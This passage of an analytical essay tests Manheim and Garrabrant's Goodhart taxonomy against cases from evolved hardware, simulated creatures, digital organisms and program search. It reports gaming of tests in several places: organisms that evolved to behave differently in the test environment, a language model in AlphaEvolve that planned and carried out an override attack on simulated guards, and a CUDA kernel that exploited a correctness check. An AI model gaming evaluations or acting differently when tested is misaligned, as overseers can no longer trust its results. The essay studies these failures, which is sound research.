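The radio fits less well. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regime change, the boundary a is a value of the score. The hypothetical receiver in the earlier example scored 2.68 during a steady spell. A real oscillator running steadily at 21,500 Hz with an amplitude of 0.1 volts would also score 2.68, because 0.00012 × 21,500 is 2.58 and the amplitude adds 0.10. No value of a can separate the two circuits, even though the oscillator is a decent start on the task and the receiver is useless.

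The plain wires in Thompson's experiment, which scored barely above zero, are even further from the model.

One can keep the extremal category by putting the boundary in the state space instead, so that M and G are related one way in one region of S and another way elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant's verbal definition allows this, since it refers to selection pushing the distribution of states into a new region. But "extremal" then has little to do with extreme scores, and a designer can't take a moderate score as a sign of safety. The category also becomes very wide, because any failure that isn't random noise happens in some region of S.

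A second difficulty is that an extremal effect is supposed to be the breakdown of a relationship that held in familiar cases, and often there were no familiar cases. None of Thompson's 50 random circuits could tell the tones apart, so nobody had observed score and ability rising together in circuits of that kind. He reasonably assumed that they would. The robotic fish at ETH Zurich fits the extremal category much better, because the researchers had recordings of real tail movements and could measure how far the policy's movements differed from them.

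### Repeatable errors and lucky ones

The regressional category can cover every case if we call the difference between M and G "noise", because any candidate that scores well through a channel then has a lot of noise. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this breadth, arguing that any natural definition of Goodhart's law that includes regressional effects will be very broad.

With normally distributed noise, the expected goal value keeps rising with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this also holds approximately for any independent noise that stays within a narrow enough band. Such noise makes the winner do worse than its score suggests, but not worse than a candidate with a lower score. Ha and Schmidhuber's top scorers did slightly worse in the real game than random play, so this kind of noise does not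 explain their result.

That something could still be a different kind of noise. A channel is an error that is zero for almost every candidate and huge for a few, so its distribution is far from normal. Calling it regressional is formally defensible, but the label is then less reassuring than usual.

Repeating the test is a more practical way to distinguish luck from a channel, because only luck fades on a second measurement. The wires' tiny advantage came from the integrator and was the same every time, so more measurements would only have confirmed it. Because it was not the random error that a designer expects, Manheim and Garrabrant's rule for ignored causes makes it a model insufficiency, which is a form of extremal Goodhart.

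The receivers depended partly on luck, since the signal had to be steady during the 2-millisecond test. That part is regressional, and a longer test would have reduced it. Learned simulators also have a regressional part if some of the excess score comes from a limited sample, as with the simulation optimisation bias.

### Gaming without a player

The adversarial category requires a second agent with a goal of its own. A circuit has no goal, so evolved exploits don't fit the category, even though they look like cheating and Sims used that word for them.

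Even if every string in a population has the goal of being copied, which it achieves by scoring well, that goal can't explain why some circuits failed. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for the cobra effect, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A string would have no old goal, so its new goal would be the metric alone. A genuine oscillator and a radio receiver would then have exactly the same goal, though only the receiver failed.

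A better argument is that the category requires two competing optimisers, not a mind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case that I think meets this weaker condition. Charles Ofria was working with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

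Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria made the inputs as varied as those in the normal environment. Some tasks sped up replication, and the organisms then evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

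Although no organism knew about the test, the normal environment favoured fast replication while Ofria's filter removed it. The organisms were therefore under two selection pressures with different targets, much as in Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial misalignment. Thompson's circuits and Sims's creatures were selected only by their scores, so even this relaxed definition excludes them.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) goes further and treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this view. When they optimised language models of two sizes against the same learned score, the larger model did not exploit it noticeably more. However, they compared only two sizes, and they also thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a score deliberately.

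Language models that write programs are the exception among the five cases. The model in AlphaEvolve proposed in its notes to attack the simulation of the three guards, and later questions did so. This is the clearest cobra effect in the collection, if one treats the model as an agent and the score as its incentive.

The question about a system override also differs from the other exploits because it interfered with the test. It stopped the guards from playing their parts, and the score depended on their answers. The radio receiver, by contrast, left Layzell's instruments as they were. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates a "Goodhart regime", in which the agent shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation measures, from a "Campbell regime", in which it works to make the evaluation less accurate. The paper offers the Campbell regime as conjecture.

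### A toy model with selection only

A small calculation shows how much selection can do without an intervention or adversary. Suppose ordinary candidates have M = G, with G drawn from a standard normal distribution. One candidate in 100,000 instead uses a channel and has M = 6 and G = 0. The search draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest M.

Across the whole population, score and goal are almost perfectly correlated. Writing p for 1/100,000, the correlation is

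√( (1 − p) / (1 + 35p) ) ≈ 0.9998

(leaving out a negligible term in p²). An experimenter who checked 1,000 random candidates would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no exception at all. The winner nevertheless gets much worse as the search grows:

| Candidates drawn | Chance that at least one uses the channel | Winner's expected M | Winner's expected G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
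| 10,000 | 10% | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 6.0 | under 0.01 |

With 100,000 candidates, for example, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them uses the channel. In that case the winner is the best of 100,000 ordinary candidates, and its goal value averages about 4.4. If any candidate does use the channel, the winner's goal value is 0, so the overall average is 0.37 × 4.4, or about 1.6. The expected goal value peaks at about 3.5, somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 candidates, and searching beyond that point lowers it.

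*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a talk, notes that a correlation is not enough to determine how a surrogate will perform under optimisation. That is true here even with a correlation of 0.9998.

Gao and colleagues measured a curve of the same shape. They had a fixed "gold" model stand in for human judges and trained proxies to imitate its preferences. One of their two ways of optimising against a proxy was pure selection, in which a language model wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best. They fitted the gold score with

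R = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, and α and β depend on the proxy. This rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls. They chose the formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it held up in a test with 60,000. They thought that extremal effects were mainly responsible for the fall.

The toy model is extremal too. About 24 per cent of candidates that score at least 4 use the channel, compared with about 97 per cent of those that score at least 5, so here the boundary does lie in the score. If the channel gave a score of 2 instead of 6, it would almost never win. The receivers and the wires could succeed with modest scores only because many of their rivals scored even lower.

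Two small changes to the model move it towards other categories. In the first, the channel adds 6 to the score without changing G, so M = G + 6. About ten candidates in a million then use the channel, and the winner is the one with the highest G among those ten, with an expected goal value of about 1.5. More searching would raise that value again, because G would determine which of the candidates using the channel won. This is regressional Goodhart with a rare and very large error. The evolved cache rules that under-reported their memory use were a little like this, since they did manage a cache and the false reports only improved their scores.

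In the second, only one candidate in a trillion uses the channel. Fewer than one in 1,000 candidates scoring at least 5.9 would then be using it, so a high scorer found by sampling would nearly always be good. An evolutionary search might still find the channel if partial versions of the exploit also scored well and selection could build on them. Because the failure would appear under evolution but nearly vanish under sampling, Garrabrant's test would point to causal Goodhart, even though the search had only selected candidates in each generation.

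This weakness in the test matters for the radio because nobody knows what share of the motherboard's 10^420 possible circuits are receivers. It is still a weak argument for the causal category, because evolution makes some strings more common than random sampling would but doesn't change what any string does.

### The cases by category

In the classifications below, evolutionary search counts as selection, as it does for Manheim and Garrabrant, and "extremal" covers unfamiliar designs as well as extreme scores.

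| Case | Best fit | Reason | Mixtures and other readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wires in the tone experiment | Extremal (model insufficiency) | A repeatable error in the integrator raised the score | Close to regressional, since the error was small and decided the outcome only because no circuit could do the task |
| Final tone circuit, judged on its own chip | None | It did what the score measured | – |
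| Final tone circuit, judged as a product | Extremal (regime change) | One chip is a good guide to others for conventional designs, but not for this one | – |
| Radio receivers | Mixed: extremal and regressional | An ignored cause produced the signal, and luck made it steady for 2 milliseconds | Causal only if loading a circuit counts as intervening on the score |
| Creatures that fell over | Extremal (regime change) | The formula counted falling as movement | – |
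| Twitching swimmers | Extremal (model insufficiency) | The integrator was accurate only for slower movement | Causal for Krakovna and Kumar, if Euler's method counts as an implementation flaw |
| Controllers in the Doom world model | Mixed: extremal and perhaps regressional | They probably reached states unlike the recordings, and a limited sample can also inflate scores | Causal if the controller's own moves count as interventions |
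| Straight lines under the triangle curve | Extremal (model insufficiency) | The points moved to where straight lines were a poor approximation | – |
| Memory exploit in the AI CUDA Engineer | Extremal, tentatively | The correctness check failed for an unusual kind of kernel | Causal for Krakovna and Kumar; a cobra effect if the language model exploited the flaw on purpose, which is unknown |
| Override question put to the guards | Adversarial (normal cobra effect) | The language model planned the attack in its notes and carried it out | Also causal, because the question changed how the guards behaved |

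## Is it a separate kind of failure

The four categories can cover every failure in these cases, but the fit is loose. "Extremal" has to include designs with unremarkable scores, and the state of the system has to include things nobody had thought about, such as radio noise. The scheme may lack a category, and Manheim and Garrabrant leave room for this by repeating Garrabrant's original wording that there are "(at least) four different mechanisms".

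### The argument from the state space

The best case for a fifth category depends on what belongs in S, the set of possible states. The argument is original and does not come from a published source, although Bird and Layzell's paper on the evolved radio supports one part of it. It has four steps:

1. Manheim and Garrabrant define the goal G and the proxy M as functions on S, so each state has exactly one goal value and one score.
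2. A designer's description of a state leaves things out. For Thompson's tone circuit, a natural description would be the 1,800-bit string and the sequence of tones.
3. If a circuit relies on something outside that description, two situations with the same description can get different scores. Thompson's best circuit, for example, scored worse in another part of the same chip, although the bits and the tones were the same.
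4. If S contains only what the designer described, M is therefore not a function on S. All four categories concern a relationship between two functions on S, so none of them applies as defined.

Some of Layzell's oscillators illustrate the third step even better. With the same switch settings, a circuit could oscillate or fail to, depending on whether someone had just unplugged a soldering iron.

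The argument fails if S contains the full physical state, including the chip, the room and the power supply. Two situations that get different scores are then different states, so M is a function again and the existing categories apply.

Manheim and Garrabrant's wording mostly supports this second reading. They introduce S as the states of the system, not of anyone's model of it. Their account of the cobra effect allows for variables outside the regulator's model, since the agent exploits a cause that was "unobserved or constant in the structure the regulator initially considered". But they also write that an intervention "changes the state-space", which is hard to square with an S that already contains every physical possibility.

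Even on the narrow reading, the argument proves less than it seems to. Thompson tested every string in his run on the same corner of the same chip, so each string had a single score, apart from measurement noise and changes in temperature. M was therefore a function of the string while the hidden conditions stayed the same. Moving the circuit after the search revealed that M also depended on those conditions.

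The radio receivers are also a problem for the argument. If the radio noise in the laboratory had been identical during every test, each receiver would have had one definite score and one definite goal value, but its output would still have been weak and erratic. So the argument does little to explain why the receivers failed, and applies best to the tone circuit, which arguably didn't fail.

### Devices that build their own sensors

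Bird and Layzell give a different reason for taking the designer's description seriously. They argue that if a device can build its own sensors, the number of dimensions in a model of it will have to change over time. A list of switch settings may describe the motherboard well enough until a circuit starts responding to radio waves. Predicting the output then requires measuring the radio waves too.

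They make this point about Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear, the only earlier device they put in the same class as the radio. Pask, a British cybernetician, grew the first one with his colleague Stafford Beer one night in London in 1956 or 1957. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes in it. Iron threads form between the electrodes where the most current flows. A thread conducts better than the solution around it, so it draws more current and tends to last, while a thread that carries no current dissolves. The total current is limited, so the threads compete for it.

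Pask and Beer wanted to see whether the threads could adapt to sound, for which the apparatus had no designed input. They connected one or more electrodes to an output device and rewarded a response to sound by increasing the current, which let the threads grow further. The reward did not specify what should grow. They trailed a microphone out of an upstairs window to pick up the dawn traffic on Baker Street, and Pask, watching the dish, announced that it was growing an ear.

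Pask later trained a dish for about half a day until it could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, and grew others that detected magnetism or differences in acidity. *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors* describes this as expanding the dimensionality of the device's "distinction-space", roughly the number of independent features it could tell apart. The evidence is thin because Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the system, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication.

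Engineers deliberately avoid this kind of sensitivity in ordinary electronics. *Glamour muscles* (2023) quotes Pask's remark that a valve that responds to temperature or vibration as well as to its electrical input is "to this extent a bad valve". Engineers choose good valves and ignore the remaining imperfections, so a short description of a circuit is normally enough.

Bird and Layzell think a device can develop a new sensor only if it exists in the physical world, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many features of their surroundings. Pask's threads met these conditions because they started as raw material and were sensitive to vibration, heat, chemistry and magnetic fields. Layzell's transistors did too, because nothing kept them within their normal operating ranges.

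### New variables and new rules

Bird and Layzell draw on the work of Peter Cariani, who proposed a test for this sort of novelty. His *Emergence of new signal-primitives in neural systems* (1997) contrasts new combinations of existing elements, such as new strings of letters, with new kinds of element, such as a new letter of the alphabet. An observer can tell the two apart by checking whether they must measure a new independent quantity to keep predicting the system. Each such quantity adds one dimension to the observer's model, while recombination adds none.

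*Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997) discusses this idea as "emergence relative to a model". At first a model predicts the system correctly, then the system departs from the predictions, and finally a new model predicts it correctly again. The emergence is syntactic if the new model adds a relationship between the old variables, and semantic if it adds a variable. Bonabeau and Dessalles also require the new description to be shorter overall. A model without radio waves would have to list a receiver's erratic frequencies one by one, whereas a model with them can describe the circuit as an amplifier of radio noise. The tone circuit is still at the middle stage, because Thompson and Layzell suspected a stray capacitance but never identified the quantity that carries the timing.

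By this test, only some of the exploits and surprises involve a new variable:

| Case | What the designer's description lacked | New variable? |
|---|---|---|
| Final tone circuit, moved to another chip | The electrical quirks of the individual chip | Yes |
| Radio receivers | Radio waves from the PCs | Yes |
| Wafer's kernel that read beyond its memory limit | Whatever the chip's memory held beforehand | Yes |
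| Plain wires in the tone experiment | The integrator's slightly different response to fast and slow waves | No |
| Twitching swimmers | The energy that Euler's method adds to fast movement | No |
| Creatures that fell over | The distance a tall body covers by falling | No |
| Straight lines under the triangle curve | The gap between the lines and the true curve | No |

Someone who knows the positions and speeds of a swimmer's parts, the state of its controller and the length of the time step can calculate its next state exactly by using the formula in the code instead of the laws of motion. This agrees with Bird and Layzell's view that simulating the evolution of a new sensor is practically impossible, because a programmer has to specify in advance how the environment can affect each sensor. Wafer's kernel was software too, but it ran on a real chip whose memory held data from earlier work.

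A missing variable can also affect the goal instead of the score. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this in a second version of the ignored additional cause, where the goal depends on both the score and a variable X. The robotic fish at ETH Zurich is an example, since its real thrust depended on vortices that the simulator left out.

A category defined by missing variables would therefore include the radios and exclude Sims's swimmers, although both raised their scores in ways their designers overlooked. A category that covers both needs a broader definition, such as "the designer's model was incomplete", which causes a different problem.

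Bonabeau and Dessalles also conclude that emergence is a feature of the observer's description and not of the system. Whether a variable is missing depends on the observer too. Layzell's fitness function made no allowance for radio noise, but a radio engineer's might have. This is less of a problem for Goodhart's law than it may be for emergence, because a Goodhart failure already depends on whose goal is at stake.

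### Are all Goodhart failures failures of the model?

If every Goodhart failure involves an incomplete model, a category for incomplete models would include the other four. Mateusz, who wrote a rival typology for the research group Convergence Analysis, comes close to this view, tracing all Goodhart problems to misunderstandings of how an intervention, a target and a measurement affect one another. Manheim and Garrabrant disagree. In their windmill example, the builder understands the winds perfectly but still causes a Goodhart failure. The disagreement is partly about words, since Mateusz counts failing to foresee the effects of one's own action as a misunderstanding.

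Regressional effects are a clearer counterexample. A basketball scout may have a perfectly accurate model of how height relates to ability, including how widely players of the same height differ. If height is the only information available, the scout will still choose a tall player who turns out worse than the best one.

Mateusz's definition excludes such cases. Under it, a Goodhart failure occurs only if the result is disappointing and the person then sees that they should have acted differently, but the scout chose correctly given that only height was known. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also doubts that regressional effects belong under Goodhart's law, because height predicts ability just as well after someone starts selecting on it. It favors reserving the name for failures that go beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure.

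So the objection is strong against the broad definition, at least for anyone who excludes regressional effects. It is weaker against a category limited to missing variables. A wind gauge that reads too low in strong winds needs a corrected formula but no new variable, so it would stay in the extremal category. But the narrower category would still include everything that Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, which they already divide between regressional and extremal effects.

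### Hidden conditions as noise

A hidden condition can be treated mathematically as another source of noise. Suppose a design's score is a + b·h, where h is the hidden condition, a is the design's average performance in use, and b measures how strongly the design depends on h. In the laboratory h is always 1, so the score is a + b. In use h averages 0. If a and b are independent across designs and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 9 and 1, designs that score 10 in the laboratory will average 9 in use, which is ordinary regressional Goodhart.

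The noise in this example varies only between designs. A design gets the same score each time the laboratory repeats the test, so the experimenter sees no noise and has no obvious reason to discount the 10. The variance of a design's score across conditions is b² × Var(h), which is zero while h stays constant, so the experimenter has to change h to measure b.

The statistician is right that a missing variable does not require a new category. But calling it noise is risky, because someone might then try to average it out over more tests, which would not help here.

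### Channels that serve the goal

Using a channel that the designer did not model is not in itself a kind of failure. Thompson's tone circuit relied on an effect outside its designer's model, and that effect helped it do the task. Pask's dish also used an unmodelled channel, and it did what he and Beer wanted.

One can avoid this by requiring that the score diverge from the goal. But then that requirement identifies the failure, and the channel only explains how it happened. Noise also only explains how a failure happened, since selecting on a noisy score can still produce excellent results.

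Majka and El-Mhamdi separate outcome from mechanism completely. They sort cases by what happens among candidates above a threshold as the threshold rises:

| Outcome | Correlation between score and goal | Expected goal value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
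| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

This can put cases with the same mechanism into different rows, which is useful for channels that may help or harm. But the definitions concern a limit that a real search may never approach. In the earlier toy model, one candidate in 100,000 uses a channel to score exactly 6, and only ordinary candidates score higher. By these definitions the model is a case of "no Goodhart", even though a search of a million candidates would almost certainly pick an exploit.

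### Mistakes in a causal diagram

Mateusz sorts failures by which part of a causal diagram was wrong. A structural error is a mistake about which variables exist or which ones affect which others. One example is "blue zones", regions where unusually many people seem to live past 100. More recent evidence suggests that poor records and fraud raised the number of reported centenarians without anyone living longer.

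In a functional error, the variables are right but the formula is wrong. Biologists once expected an animal's resting energy use to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, but Max Kleiber's observations in the 1930s suggested a power of 3/4. For an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another, the old formula predicts about 460 times the energy use and Kleiber's predicts 1,000 times. The last kind of error concerns randomness, as when an insurer assumes that extremely severe accidents are much rarer than they are.

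Mateusz also asks why the diagram was wrong. It may have been wrong from the start (a learning failure), or correct at first but out of date by the time someone acted on it (a transfer failure). In a non-interference failure, the action itself seems to make the diagram wrong, because some of the action's effects pass through "invisible side channels" that the diagram leaves out.

The receivers involve a structural error, since Layzell's formula left out a path from the PCs to the frequency reading. The twitching swimmers involve a functional error. The GenProg program that deleted the target files is closest to a non-interference failure, because running it changed the test for all the other programs.

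Mateusz concedes that, strictly speaking, nobody can change a correct causal diagram by acting on its variables. If an action appears to do so, the diagram was missing something. This is much the same difficulty as the one about S, since side channels are invisible only when one judges the action by the agent's own incomplete diagram.

The typology does not put the cases outside Garrabrant's four categories either. Mateusz identifies extremal Goodhart with a special case of functional error and causal Goodhart with a failure to understand the structure. Regressional Goodhart arises when an action affects the measurement directly as well as through the target. Loading a receiver affected the frequency reading without producing an oscillator, which matches that description. The receivers also involve a misunderstood structure, so they could be regressional, causal or both. Unlike Krakovna and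 Kumar's mapping, the typology does not classify exploits of simulator bugs, and it mentions reward hacking only as future work.

### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a related problem "model splintering". When a more detailed model replaces a simpler one, concepts that were clear in the old model can become ambiguous. For example, the ideal gas law describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature. The van der Waals equation also depends on which gas it is, so a single state in the old model splits into one for nitrogen, another for oxygen, and so on. The model splintering formalism represents a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution, so we can state exactly which feature the old model lacked.

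Thompson's bit string splinters in this way. Once the individual chip becomes a feature, "this string tells the tones apart" becomes a separate claim about each chip. The goal splinters too, because someone who asked for a working circuit now has to decide which chips it should work on.

But splintering happens when the designer's model changes, and an exploit can succeed long before that. The receivers got their high scores while Layzell's model still left out radio noise. The concept therefore describes the moment when he looked at the oscilloscope better than it describes the search that produced the receivers.

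### Fifth category, subtype or second axis

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out that the existing list defines regressional and extremal effects statistically but adversarial ones in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. The post ultimately accepts this mix as the best anyone can realistically do, and suggests testing the scheme by sorting many examples into it, including some from AI.

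The evolved circuits, creatures and programs are a small test of this kind. Some fit more than one of the four existing categories, but none clearly falls outside them all. This counts against adding a fifth category, which would be most useful if some failures fitted nowhere else. On the full physical reading of S, every failure fits an existing category. On the narrow reading, a fifth category would have to either exclude most of the simulator exploits or absorb much of the existing scheme.

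Calling it a subtype would be closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's approach, since their scheme already includes the ignored additional cause. But a channel does not belong to any single category. The thigh-worn step counter that registers pedalling as steps produces a regressional or extremal effect if a doctor selects patients by their counts, but a cobra effect if staff paid by the step take up cycling.

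A second axis of classification works better than a separate category. The four existing categories describe how optimisation broke the link between score and goal. The second axis describes whether the designer's model lacked a variable, contained a wrong formula or was correct, and it applies to failures in any category.

The taxonomy's adversarial category already overlaps with the others. Manheim and Garrabrant write that in adversarial cases, other agents create effects "following any of the earlier paradigms". In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim goes further and says that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failure modes caused by misaligned goals or failures of coordination. On that view, calling a failure "adversarial" identifies who or what caused it but explains little about how the score diverged from the goal.

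The second axis also helps explain which repairs worked. When the model lacks a variable, testing under varied conditions can expose designs that depend on it, as Thompson found when he used several chips. A wrong formula gives the same misleading score under all those conditions, so Sims had to replace his integrator, and Georgiev and colleagues the straight lines in their triangle problem. The twitching swimmers and a tone circuit on the wrong chip are both extremal, so a designer could not tell from that label alone which repair to try.

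It is not always clear whether a model is missing a variable or has the wrong formula. Layzell had already guarded against mains hum, so in one sense his model included electrical interference. Radio noise could then count as a missing variable, or as interference at frequencies above the 60 Hz limit in his formula.
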